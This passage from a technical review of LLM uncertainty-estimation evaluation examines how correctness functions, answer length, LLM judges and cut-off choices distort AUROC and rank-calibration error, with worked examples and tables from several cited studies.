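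The distortion can be much larger if the uncertainty score and the labelling errors share a cause. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are true, 40 are false, and half of each kind are long. The correctness function accepts only the short true answers, so it labels 30 answers correct and 70 incorrect. Thirty of those 70 are true, so a = 0 and b = 30/70 ≈ 0.43.

| Uncertainty score | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
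|---|---|---|
| Detects false answers, unrelated to length | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Higher for long answers, otherwise uninformative | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Higher for short answers, otherwise uninformative | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The first score's AUROC falls as the formula predicts. The second score contains no information about truth, yet its AUROC is much higher, because every answer labelled correct is short and 50 of the 70 labelled incorrect are long. It ranks the short true answers above all the long true ones, so those comparisons average 1, where label errors unrelated to the score would give 0.5. Half of the false answers are long and rank below the short true answers, and the other half tie with them, so these comparisons average 0.75 instead of 0.5.

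Santilli and colleagues give a general argument that wrong labels can raise or lower the measured AUROC. It rises when the correctness function is more likely to wrongly accept answers to which the uncertainty method gives high confidence, and to wrongly reject answers to which it gives low confidence. Each of the four kinds of pair is then properly ordered more often than if the errors were unrelated to the method's confidence. AUROC falls when the errors run the other way. The size of the change depends on the method, so the ranking of methods can change too.

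They also conclude that errors favouring a method push its measured AUROC above its true AUROC, but this doesn't follow. Their argument compares the measured AUROC with the value that unrelated errors would have produced, which is already closer to 0.5 than the true AUROC is. If the true AUROC is 0.90 and a + b is 0.4, unrelated errors give 0.74. A correlation that adds 0.05 raises this to 0.79, which is still below 0.90. Biased labels can therefore help a method in a comparison even though its published AUROC is lower than its true AUROC.

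*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* also offers a formula for biased labels. It combines the AUROC among correctly labelled answers with the AUROC among mislabelled ones, and sets every pair with one wrong label to ½ "by symmetry". That symmetry fails if mislabelled answers are more uncertain than other answers of the same kind, as in the length example, where the formula gives 0.64 for the length-based score but the actual value is 0.86. The paper tested the formula on synthetic random data, which wouldn't expose the problem unless the simulated errors depended on the score. Its broader point, that biased labels can affect some methods differently from others, still holds.

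### Answer length in a real benchmark

Response length is a likely common cause, because several uncertainty scores and most word-overlap functions depend on it. Santilli et al. first raised the problem in a workshop paper, *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*. Two earlier studies, one that graded answers by substring overlap and one that used an LLM judge, had reached conflicting conclusions about which methods work. Santilli et al. attribute the conflict to response length, which had raised the apparent performance of scores such as sequence probability.

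In 2025, Santilli and colleagues reported the full experiment, which used four instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters: Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B. They took questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA and SQuAD, supplied the source paragraph for SQuAD, and asked for one brief but complete sentence. They labelled the answers with seven correctness functions, some at several cut-offs, which made eleven sets of labels.

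They tested eight uncertainty methods:

- sequence probability, which ranks answers exactly as NLL does;
- perplexity;
- mean token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about each next token;
- naive entropy, computed over the sampled answers without grouping them by meaning;
- semantic entropy, with and without length normalisation;
- two probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's hidden state to predict correctness, one from ROUGE-L labels and the other from the judge's labels.

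As a check they added two baselines that use nothing but the length of the answer, in tokens or in characters.

The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness function. Santilli and colleagues report that baselines using only length were competitive with the actual uncertainty methods under word-overlap and embedding labels, but ranked last under the prompted judge and AlignScore. The judge and AlignScore agreed with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

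The next table gives their rank correlations, which show where the difference comes from. The second column is the correlation between uncertainty and the number of tokens. The other columns are correlations between confidence and being labelled correct, so a useful method should have positive values there.

| Method | Uncertainty and length | ROUGE-L F1 at 0.1 | ROUGE-L F1 at 0.5 | ROUGE-L recall at 1.0 | Prompted judge |
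|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sequence probability | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Probe, ROUGE-L labels | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Naive entropy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic entropy, normalised | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probe, judge labels | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
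| Mean token entropy | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Perplexity | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The values are best compared within a column, because the largest possible correlation with a yes-or-no label depends on how many answers get each label.

With labels from ROUGE-L F1 at a cut-off of 0.1, sequence probability does no better than length alone, and with the judge's labels both are close to useless. Most of sequence probability's apparent success with word-overlap labels therefore seems to come from length. Word-overlap labels can also make perplexity look worse than the judge's labels do. Perplexity tends to fall as answers get longer, so at a cut-off of 0.5 the answers with the lowest perplexity are more often labelled incorrect, and AUROC is below 0.5. With the judge's labels, lower perplexity is modestly associated with correct answers.

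The two probes are the same kind of classifier trained on different labels, and each does best on labels like those it learned from. The ROUGE-L probe has apparently learned to recognise answers that ROUGE-L marks correct, especially short ones. The same could happen to any uncertainty score trained or tuned on the correctness function later used to evaluate it. The judge-trained probe's 0.4, the highest value in the judge column, is therefore also a little suspect, because the probe may have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

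Semantic entropy without length normalisation is almost unrelated to length, while the normalised version has a correlation of 0.3 with it. This is unexpected, because Santilli and colleagues warn that semantic entropy may inherit a length bias from the sequence probabilities it uses. The formula alone therefore doesn't show whether a measure is biased by length, even when it includes length normalisation.

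Length may also be a real sign of error. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* included answer length among 14 uncertainty methods and averaged the results over several LLM judges. Length ranked in the top three in 31% of the question-answering tests, compared with the 21% expected from a random ordering. The paper suggests that a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer. Santilli and colleagues' prompt limited every answer to one brief sentence, which perhaps left less room for this effect. A length baseline that does well under word-overlap labels is therefore a warning of bias, and the evidence of bias is that it does much worse on the same answers under more accurate labels.

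### NLL at strict cut-offs

Length bias could explain why NLL ranked last at low cut-offs and first at high ones in Huang and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment. With ROUGE-L F1 and a one-word reference, an answer that contains the reference can have up to nine words and still count as correct at a cut-off of 0.2, but only one word at 0.8. Raising the cut-off therefore labels more true but wordy answers incorrect, and these tend to have a high NLL.

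Suppose a model answers "Paris" with an NLL of 0.11, and in another run writes a full sentence with the same meaning and an NLL of 0.63. A false one-word answer to a different question has an NLL of 0.51. At the low cut-off, the sentence counts as correct, and NLL's AUROC falls because the sentence ranks as more uncertain than the false answer. At the high cut-off, the sentence counts as incorrect, and NLL's AUROC rises because the sentence ranks as more uncertain than "Paris". A score that ignores length would rate the sentence and "Paris" as equally uncertain, so it would not benefit in this way.

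This explanation is an inference that Huang and colleagues didn't test, and it is wrong if their code computed ROUGE-L as recall, as the definition in their appendix implies. Santilli and colleagues' correlations don't show whether it is right either. The correlation between sequence probability and the ROUGE-L labels falls from 0.7 at a cut-off of 0.1 to 0.4 at 0.5. But the answers in their study are full sentences, so even the lowest cut-off rejects some for their length, and very few pass at 0.5.

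A test on Huang and colleagues' answers could go as follows:

1. Confirm from the code whether ROUGE-L is F1 or recall.
2. Collect the answers that pass at 0.2 and fail at 0.8, and have people or a validated judge label them. The explanation predicts that many are true and that these are longer than the answers that pass at 0.8.
3. Recompute every method's AUROC at 0.8 using only pairs of answers with the same number of tokens.

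If NLL's lead disappears in the third step, length caused it. Otherwise, something else must have, such as unusual wording. In the example with 100 answers, comparing only answers of equal length brings both scores back to their true values, 0.80 and 0.50. On real data, the third step would also remove any real information in length, so its results need to be read alongside the human labels from the second step.

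### What an LLM judge fixes

Santilli and colleagues recommend an LLM judge partly because its errors in their data were not related to length. ROUGE-L recall has the same advantage, but it agrees less well with people, so they expect noisier AUROC estimates and a greater chance of other biases.

The evidence for the judge is good but partly indirect. The human labels served to compare correctness functions, and the case for the judge's ranking of uncertainty methods rests on its agreement with people and its indifference to length. All the answers were short replies to factual questions. Santilli and colleagues say that they don't know whether the same judge and prompt would work elsewhere, and that results may vary with the choice of either. (Averaging over several judges reduces that variation.)

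Factors other than length could also affect both the uncertainty score and the correctness label. An answer with rare words may have high uncertainty because the model assigns those words low probability, and a word-overlap function may wrongly reject it because the reference uses more common words. That would inflate the AUROC of likelihood-based scores, as length does. When a model states its confidence in words, the style of the response might affect both the stated confidence and the judge's decision.

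Their most serious concern is an evaluation in which the same model is both the judge and part of the uncertainty method. Suppose a model has learned a popular misconception. It gives the false answer, assigns it a high P(True), and then, as judge, accepts it despite the reference. The error counts as a success for the uncertainty method because a confident answer was labeled "correct". Lin and colleagues saw part of this when GPT-3.5 gave full marks to its own answer about the national anthem.

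Santilli and colleagues expect wrong labels to have a limited effect because judges make relatively few errors. This is less reassuring for an accurate model than for one that often answers wrongly. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are correct. Of the 50 wrong answers, 30 are easy to detect because they are, on average, more uncertain than 95% of the correct answers. The other 20 are confident mistakes, which are on average more uncertain than only 40% of the correct answers. The true AUROC is 0.73. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the model and accepts those 20, it mislabels only 2% of all answers, but the measured AUROC is at least 0.93. If it had instead accepted 20 of the 50 wrong answers at random, the AUROC would have stayed at about 0.73.

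An evaluator can distinguish these two cases by comparing the judge's errors with the uncertainty score on human-labelled answers. Agreement with human labels, however high, isn't enough. Among the incorrect answers, the evaluator can use AUROC to check whether the ones the judge accepted are less uncertain than the ones it rejected. Among the correct answers, a second AUROC can show whether the ones it rejected are more uncertain than the ones it accepted. In both cases, 0.5 means no relationship. In the example with 100 answers, length perfectly separates the correct answers that the judge rejected from those it accepted, while the score that detects incorrect answers gets 0.5. These checks are difficult with a good judge because there are few errors to study. At an error rate of 5%, 450 human-labelled answers would contain only about 22 errors.

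## The choice of correctness function as a source of error

An evaluator can choose among a dozen or more combinations of correctness function and cut-off, all with precedents in published work. If the choice comes after the results are in, it can favour one uncertainty method over another, whether or not anyone intends it to. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives an idea of how much can depend on it. The paper labels the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L F1 at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These are the AUROCs of six scores for Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open questions. (eRank, EigenScore and LogDet all measure how varied the model's internal representations are.)

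| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy ranks fourth with ROUGE-L labels and first with the judge's labels. The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in AUROC for perplexity, calculated by dividing the decrease of 0.268 by the lower value, 0.584. Dividing by the starting value, 0.852, gives 31%. The decrease is 76% of perplexity's original lead over chance.

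The judge doesn't lower every AUROC. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, it raises the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832. Most of the differences shrink when the prompt includes five examples of the expected answer format. Averaged over three datasets, eRank's AUROC for the Llama model drops by 0.127 without examples and by 0.029 with them.

Three people rated 200 of the answers, and the judge agreed with them much more closely than ROUGE-L did (0.723 against 0.142). But many of those answers were chosen because ROUGE-L and the judge conflicted on them. One of the two must be wrong about each such answer, so the sample shows which is more often right when they conflict, but overstates how often each is wrong on ordinary answers.

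### Picking the function that suits a method

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* measures how much a method can gain from a favourable choice of correctness function. It compares how often each of 14 methods reached the top three under an average of LLM judges with how often it did so when the correctness function and its settings were chosen to favour that method. Eight of the methods are listed here.

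| Method | Top three, reference | Top three, favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum token log-probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| NLL of the greedy answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Minimum token log-probability scores an answer by its least probable token alone. With a favourable correctness function, it ranks in the top three in half of the tests, up from one in eight. Answer length ranks in the top three in 56% of the tests, although it measures only how much the model wrote.

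Only three methods can rank in the top three under any one correctness function. But the favourable frequencies of the 14 methods add up to 5.25, so on an average test about five methods could be placed in the top three by choosing a suitable function for each.

Some of this gain would occur even if no function were biased. If two methods are equally good and an evaluator tries five functions with independent errors, the chance that at least one function puts a given method ahead is 31 in 32. Real correctness functions share many of their errors, so the true chance is lower, but the best of several noisy results is still better, on average, than the method's true performance.

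An evaluator can also make a favourable choice of correctness function through the software package they install. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and BLEU counts shared runs of up to four. According to the paper, a widely used implementation returns zero for ROUGE-2 if either text has fewer than two words, and for BLEU if either has fewer than four. The answer "Paris" therefore scores 0 even when the reference is also "Paris". Most references in these datasets have one or two words, so this affects a large share of the labels. BLEU scores are also generally low, so the common cut-off of 0.5 is a poor choice.

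On CoQA and SQuAD, judges and word-overlap functions tend to rank the methods differently. Oddly, the judges' rankings are closer to those from ROUGE-2 and BLEU than to those from the other ROUGE variants. Because of how ROUGE-2 and BLEU treat short answers, similar rankings from two functions seem to be weak evidence that both label answers well.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare reporting only the best settings of an uncertainty method, such as its sampling temperature, to p-hacking, which means running many analyses and publishing the one that gives a significant result. The comparison applies at least as well to the correctness function, because changing it can raise a method's AUROC without changing any uncertainty scores.

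### Averaging over judges

For question answering, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* recommends using several judges:

1. Generate the answers and compute every uncertainty score once.
2. Have a judge label all the answers. Repeat this with other judge models, other prompts and fresh samples from the same judge.
3. Compute a separate AUROC from each set of labels.
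4. Average these AUROCs for each method.

One might instead call an answer correct if most judges accept it, then compute a single AUROC, which can give a different result. In this example, three judges label four answers, listed from most to least confident.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | correct | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
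| 3 | incorrect | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| 4 | incorrect | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The average of the three AUROCs is 0.75, but the majority labels give an AUROC of 1.00. The labels determine which pairs of answers AUROC compares, and with the majority labels it compares only the pairs that contain answer 1.

Averaging the AUROCs reduces the influence of any one judge, but random label errors still pull the average towards 0.5. Suppose half of the answers are truly correct, the true AUROC is 0.80, and each of three judges gets 10% of the labels wrong at random. The expected AUROC is then 0.74 for each judge and for the mean of the three. If the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time and gives 0.78, which is closer to the true value. However, voting hides how much the results vary between judges and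 adds its own cut-off, the number of judges who must agree. For ranking methods on the same answers, averaging the AUROCs seems safer, because random errors shrink every method's distance from 0.5 by the same factor.

With a single judge, the standard deviation of an AUROC reached 0.04 in the paper's tests, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08. That is as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four judges cut the standard deviation by about half, and using more than ten reduced it little further.

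These figures come from repeatedly drawing AUROCs at random from a pool of 14 judge calls, so the halving follows from the sampling method. The standard deviation of an average of n independent draws is proportional to 1/√n, which reduces 0.04 to 0.020 with four judges and 0.013 with ten. Real judges aren't independent. Of the 16 judge configurations the paper lists, 11 are Llama 3 models with different sizes, prompts and temperatures, and adding more of them can't cancel out a tendency they share. Llama 3 models also wrote some of the answers. Averaging within each model family first, and then across families, would stop one family from dominating the result.

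The standard deviation across judges describes each method's AUROC separately. The difference between two methods' AUROCs may vary less, as with sampling error, though it could vary more if judges differ in which method they favour. The evaluator can check this by computing the difference under each judge and taking the standard deviation of those differences.

Using a judge costs little, since it only has to reply yes or no. Judging all the paper's experiments cost about $40.

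Disagreement between judges can also reveal faulty questions. In the paper, most of the 15 TriviaQA questions with the greatest disagreement had obvious labelling problems. One asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, with the reference answer "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "Wild Cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year". An evaluator should remove questions like these, but not every question on which judges disagree. That would also discard borderline answers, and the remaining answers would probably be easier for any uncertainty score to rank.

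### Ambiguous questions and unreliable judges

Correctness functions are harder to apply when a question has several right answers. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses passages from Abg-CoQA, a version of CoQA with deliberately ambiguous questions. In one passage, a girl's mother finds a red book and later a green one, and the question is "What colour was it?" Either colour is acceptable, and so is asking which book is meant.

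They labelled the answers of four OPT models to 50 such questions by hand, then checked three correctness functions against their labels.

| OPT model | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | Mistral Small as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 80% | 76% | 84% |
| 6.7B | 72% | 78% | 84% |
| 13B | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| 30B | 76% | 82% | 86% |

ROUGE-L rejected between 23% and 31% of the acceptable answers. Each percentage in the table has a standard error of four to six points, so the evidence that GPT-3.5 beats ROUGE-L is fairly good, while Mistral Small's advantage is doubtful.

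Ilia and Aziz conclude that the ROUGE-L rule can considerably affect AUROC, and that it hurts the most informative measures most. A good measure assigns low uncertainty to an acceptable answer, so its AUROC falls when the correctness function wrongly marks that answer as incorrect, whereas a poor measure may have assigned the answer high uncertainty anyway. Under the formula for random label errors, a high AUROC also falls more than a low one.

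The paper promotes its own measure, the share of sampled answers that a language model considers adequate. Its main tests use GPT-3.5 to label answers, which involves a similar kind of judgement, so the measure and the labels could share mistakes. This worry is less serious because the measure also came out ahead with the hand labels.

Later work has studied how to correct for judges that make systematic errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated how often one model's answers beat another's. When the judge was substantially biased, the 90% confidence intervals computed from its raw labels never contained the true value. Intervals that also used a small set of human labels had the intended coverage. One of the corrections subtracts the judge's average error, measured on the human-labelled answers, from its average over all the answers. This works for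 averages such as a win rate or the share of correct answers, but AUROC depends on pairs of labels, so subtracting an average error doesn't correct it.

A small manual check can give too much confidence in the judge. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) found one mismatch between judge and human in a manual inspection of 100 outputs, and concludes that judge noise doesn't materially affect its results. Even if the judge had labelled all 100 outputs, one error would be compatible with a true error rate of about 5%. For a model that is right 95% of the time, random errors at that rate would move AUROC much closer to 0.5.

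### Tasks with exact checks

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so the evaluator needs no judge. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* uses two such tasks. In BigCodeBench, the model completes Python code, and unit tests check it. In COLLIE, the model writes a text that must satisfy stated constraints, and a program checks whether it does.

These tasks can also be used to test the judges, by comparing how methods rank under the judge's labels and under the exact ones. On COLLIE, only the largest models produced rankings that correlated with the exact one, and only with a modified prompt. The usual prompt asks whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected answer, but texts with different meanings can satisfy the same constraints. The modified prompt presents the expected answer as an example and asks whether the proposed answer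 is correct. The judge's sampling temperature mattered much less than its prompt.

This is strong evidence that a judge prompt can fail when reused on a new kind of task, but weaker evidence against judges on TriviaQA, where correctness usually depends on whether the answer means the same as the reference.

Evaluators don't choose a cut-off when they use an exact check, but the check may still have one built in. BigCodeBench counts a program as correct only if it passes every test, which amounts to a cut-off of 1.0 on the share of tests passed. A program that fails one test gets the same label as one that doesn't run. But the benchmark's rule is the same for everyone, so nobody can adjust it to suit a method.

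The bigger drawback is that the task has changed. The paper found that no method was best everywhere. EigenScore and the NLL of the greedy answer did well on code, but the methods that led in question answering were not always the same. The proportion of correct answers also falls, from 54% to 96% on the question-answering sets, by the judges' labels, to between 7% and 35% on BigCodeBench.

Chen and colleagues want every uncertainty method to pass tests on code or mathematics before anyone applies it to open-ended text. They argue that if a method can't separate right from wrong answers where the distinction is unambiguous, it has no credibility elsewhere. This requirement seems too strict for methods built for a particular kind of text. Semantic entropy relies on a model that recognises when two sentences imply each other, and that model may not be able to tell whether two programs do the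 same thing. If semantic entropy failed on code for that reason, it could still work on trivia questions. The requirement makes more sense for a method presented as general.

### Known labels from multiple-choice questions

*MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the correctness function in another way. The work was prompted by a confidence score based on Ecc, which ranked anywhere from first to last on CoQA as τ changed. Different judges, and even repeated calls to the same judge, also disagreed about whether an answer was right.

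Multiple-choice datasets already say which option is correct. Liu and colleagues turn each question into a free-form one, hide the options, and then treat each option as if the model had written it:

1. Put the question into a free-form prompt, such as "Climate is generally described in terms of what?"
2. Insert one option as the answer, for example "sand" or "local weather conditions".
3. Compute the confidence score for that text. Likelihood scores use the probability the model gives it. Similarity scores compare it with 20 answers that the model generated itself.
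4. Repeat this for every option and question, and compute AUROC with the dataset's own labels.

QASC is a science dataset with eight options per question, so the 926 questions used from it give 926 correct answers and 6,482 incorrect ones. The labels don't require a threshold τ or depend on how an answer is worded.

It is less clear whether the results carry over to free-form answers. Liu and colleagues compared their rankings on QASC with those from the ordinary procedure, in which GPT-4o-mini graded the model's own answers. They tested six scores based on similarity between samples and six based on the model's internal states. The Spearman correlations between the published rankings are as follows.

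| Cut-off on the judge's grade | Similarity scores | Internal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The agreement is excellent at a cut-off of 0.9 but poor for the similarity scores at the other two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which cut-off gives the most reliable ranking, so a match at one of three is modest support. The rankings also correspond to their Llama-2-7B results, where three of the internal scores have AUROCs of 0.775, 0.776 and 0.777, so the order of those three could easily have been different.

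Results for newer models suggest that multiple-choice and question-answering evaluations can rank uncertainty scores differently. With Llama-3-8B, P(True) has the highest AUROC of all 12 scores on all five multiple-choice datasets. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, whose models include Llama-3-8B, P(True) reached the top three in only a quarter of the question-answering tests. The two papers use different datasets and compare P(True) with different methods, but the difference may also arise because a model can easily recognise a wrong answer supplied by someone else and still accept its own mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that the multiple-choice options may not resemble anything the model would write.

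The method also can't test scores that are assigned to a whole question rather than to each option. Semantic entropy would give all eight options the same value, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

In most multiple-choice studies the model sees the options and picks one, which changes the task further. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) gave five audio models the same questions with and without options. When a model got one question right and another wrong in multiple choice, the first received the better open-ended score only 65% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Some questions also can't be answered without the options, so *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) had to drop 78 of the 1,000 questions in one benchmark.

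The question format can also change which confidence signal works best. *CritiCal* (2025) asked models to state either their uncertainty about a question or their confidence in their answer. Stated confidence had the better ECE and AUROC on multiple-choice questions, but stated uncertainty had the better ECE on open-ended ones. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting a model abstain gave an AUROC of only 0.63 on ScienceQA, and suggests that the options lead models to choose one. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) tested whether the text placed around an answer reverses a comparison of confidence measures. By AUROC, there were 10 reversals in 15 free-form settings, 11 when the answer had to match a reference exactly, and none in multiple choice, so a study confined to multiple choice would have missed the problem.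 *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) used only multiple choice and warns against extending its findings to open-ended generation.

Liu and colleagues' method works well as a complement to the usual evaluation, which is how they intend it to be used. A confidence score that ranks highly in both evaluations is less likely to do so because of the correctness function. If a score ranks highly only on multiple-choice options, it needs testing on the model's own answers.

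### What a paper should report

The evaluator can remove most of the room for selection by fixing the correctness function and cut-off before computing any AUROC, or by choosing them on separate questions. Readers also need enough detail to judge the choice:

- The correctness function, in enough detail to reproduce it. For word overlap this includes the software, whether the score is F1 or recall, and what happens to very short answers. For a judge it includes the model version, the full prompt, the temperature and the rule for reading its reply. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* counts any reply that contains "yes" as correct, for instance.
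- The cut-off, the reason for it, and whether a score exactly at the cut-off passes.
- The number of correct and incorrect answers for each model and dataset, since accuracy averaged over datasets can hide one with only a handful of either.
- Agreement with people, as a count of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. The sample should include enough answers from each labelled group, and the paper should say how it chose them and who rated them. A sample chosen for conflicts, like the one in *The Illusion of Progress*, needs reweighting before it can estimate an overall error rate.
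- The AUROC of every method, including the rivals, over a range of cut-offs and with at least one correctness function of a different type. With judges, this means the result for each judge as well as the average.

Chen and colleagues propose summarising an uncertainty method's performance across its settings with a single number, the area under the curve of AUROC against the setting. A similar average over the correctness threshold τ would make it harder to report only the best threshold, but the evaluator would still choose the range. The full curve of AUROC against τ is more informative and takes up little space in an appendix.

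Publishing the generated answers with their references and uncertainty scores would let other researchers apply a different correctness function without running the model again. Ilia and Aziz released their generations and human labels, so others can try a different judge on the same answers.

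## Measures that use the graded score directly

Evaluators don't have to convert a graded correctness score into right-or-wrong labels. CPA avoids choosing a cut-off by averaging AUROC over all of them, and several other measures use no cut-off. Rank-calibration error (RCE) checks whether average correctness falls as uncertainty rises. The C index measures how often the less uncertain of two answers is also the more correct one. A rejection curve shows how much average correctness improves when a system discards its most uncertain answers.

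### Rank-calibration error

Huang and colleagues define RCE using reg(u), the average correctness of answers with uncertainty u. If reg(u) falls steadily as u rises, the 10% of answers with the lowest uncertainty are also the 10% with the highest expected correctness, and the same is true of any other percentage. RCE is the average departure from this match:

RCE = E | P(reg(U′) ≥ reg(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U) |,

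where U is the uncertainty of a random answer and U′ is an independent copy. The best value is 0. Because reg is unknown, they estimate RCE from bins:

1. Sort the answers by uncertainty and divide them into 20 bins of equal size.
2. Average the uncertainty and the correctness scores in each bin.
3. For each bin, find the share of the other bins whose uncertainty is as low or lower, and the share whose correctness is as high or higher.
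4. Take the absolute difference between the two shares, and average it over all the answers.

If four bins have average correctness of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, the middle two are in the wrong order. Each of those two has a difference of 1/3, and the outer two have a difference of 0. The estimate is the average of these four differences, 1/6.

An indication diagram shows where an uncertainty score ranks answers wrongly. It plots each bin's percentile for correctness against its percentile for uncertainty, so a rank-calibrated score follows the falling diagonal. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, with ROUGE-L as the correctness function, negative log-likelihood has a rank-calibration error (RCE) of 0.038 and stays close to the diagonal. Eccentricity has an RCE of 0.151, and its diagram shows high uncertainty for many good answers. Nearly all the example answers that Huang and colleagues print, both right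 and wrong, are at the 99.9th percentile of eccentricity, which suggests that many answers share almost the same value.

Platt scaling can't lower RCE because it keeps the answers in the same order, but recalibration by binning can because it may reorder them. Huang and colleagues compute the average correctness of each bin on half of the data, then use those averages as the new confidence scores for the other half. If the fifteenth bin had better answers than the tenth, its answers now rank as more confident. For semantic entropy on TriviaQA with GPT-3.5, this lowered RCE from 0.059 to 0.026 with ROUGE-L, and from 0.209 to 0.047 with METEOR. They point out that the new order is specific to the benchmark.

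In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) see the same reordering as a drawback because it can change a score's performance unpredictably. They prefer a form of isotonic regression that keeps the answers in order. Huang and colleagues' statement that isotonic regression cannot improve rank-calibration is true only of versions that keep every value distinct. The ordinary version gives neighbouring groups the same value when they are out of order. In the four-bin example, it would merge the middle two groups, and the RCE, as defined, would be 0.

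### What a low RCE can hide

RCE ignores how large the differences in correctness are. Suppose the more confident half of a model's answers is right 71% of the time and the other half 69%. Confidence ranks the two halves correctly, so RCE is 0 by its definition, but AUROC is only about 0.51.

A score that separates right from wrong perfectly can have a much worse RCE, because the definition requires correctness to keep falling as uncertainty rises, and correctness can't fall within a group of answers that are all correct. The next table shows extreme cases with binary labels and a very large sample. Half of the answers are correct in the last two rows.

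| Uncertainty score | AUROC | RCE by the definition | RCE from 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Continuous, unrelated to correctness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Two values, with 71% and 69% correct | 0.51 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Continuous, perfect separation | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Two values, perfect separation | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate can differ from the definition because equal-size bins split answers with tied uncertainty. Those bins then differ in correctness only by chance, and the estimator counts these differences as ranking errors.

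Huang and colleagues want a measure that doesn't depend on how well the model answers. But the RCE of the continuous perfect score rises from 0.25 to 0.41 when 90% of the answers are correct instead of 50%. Graded correctness scores make exact ties between bins rarer, but several bins may still have almost the same average on TriviaQA, where most ROUGE-L scores are near 0 or 1.

The table also helps interpret published values. GPT-3.5's stated confidence has an RCE of 0.487 on Natural Questions, close to the 0.50 of a constant score, so the model probably gave nearly the same confidence every time. For base Llama 2 on SQuAD with METEOR, NLL has an RCE of 0.419. That is worse than the 0.35 expected from a random order, which suggests that less certain answers often got higher METEOR scores.

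RCE still depends on the correctness function. For Llama-2-chat on SQuAD at a temperature of 0.6, Deg has an RCE of 0.065 when sentence embeddings measure correctness and 0.303 when METEOR does, which moves it from third of five scores to last. The results for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA also change:

| Uncertainty score | RCE with ROUGE-L | RCE with METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.038 | 0.146 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.209 |
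| Deg | 0.126 | 0.131 |
| EigV | 0.129 | 0.131 |
| Eccentricity | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Stated confidence | 0.181 | 0.194 |

Semantic entropy drops from second place to last, but Huang and colleagues describe the ranking as robust to the correctness function. As evidence, they say that NLL's RCE on TriviaQA stays between 0.037 and 0.065 across four functions. Those values match the SQuAD results in their table, so they seem to have named the wrong dataset.

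RCE also depends on sample size. With a fifth of the TriviaQA answers, NLL's RCE rises from 0.038 to 0.061, and semantic entropy's rises from 0.059 to 0.098. Smaller bins have noisier averages, so more of them end up in the wrong order by chance. Huang and colleagues call the results fairly stable, and NLL still has the lower RCE. However, comparing RCE across datasets of different sizes is risky because a bin has about 566 answers on TriviaQA and 50 on Meadow.

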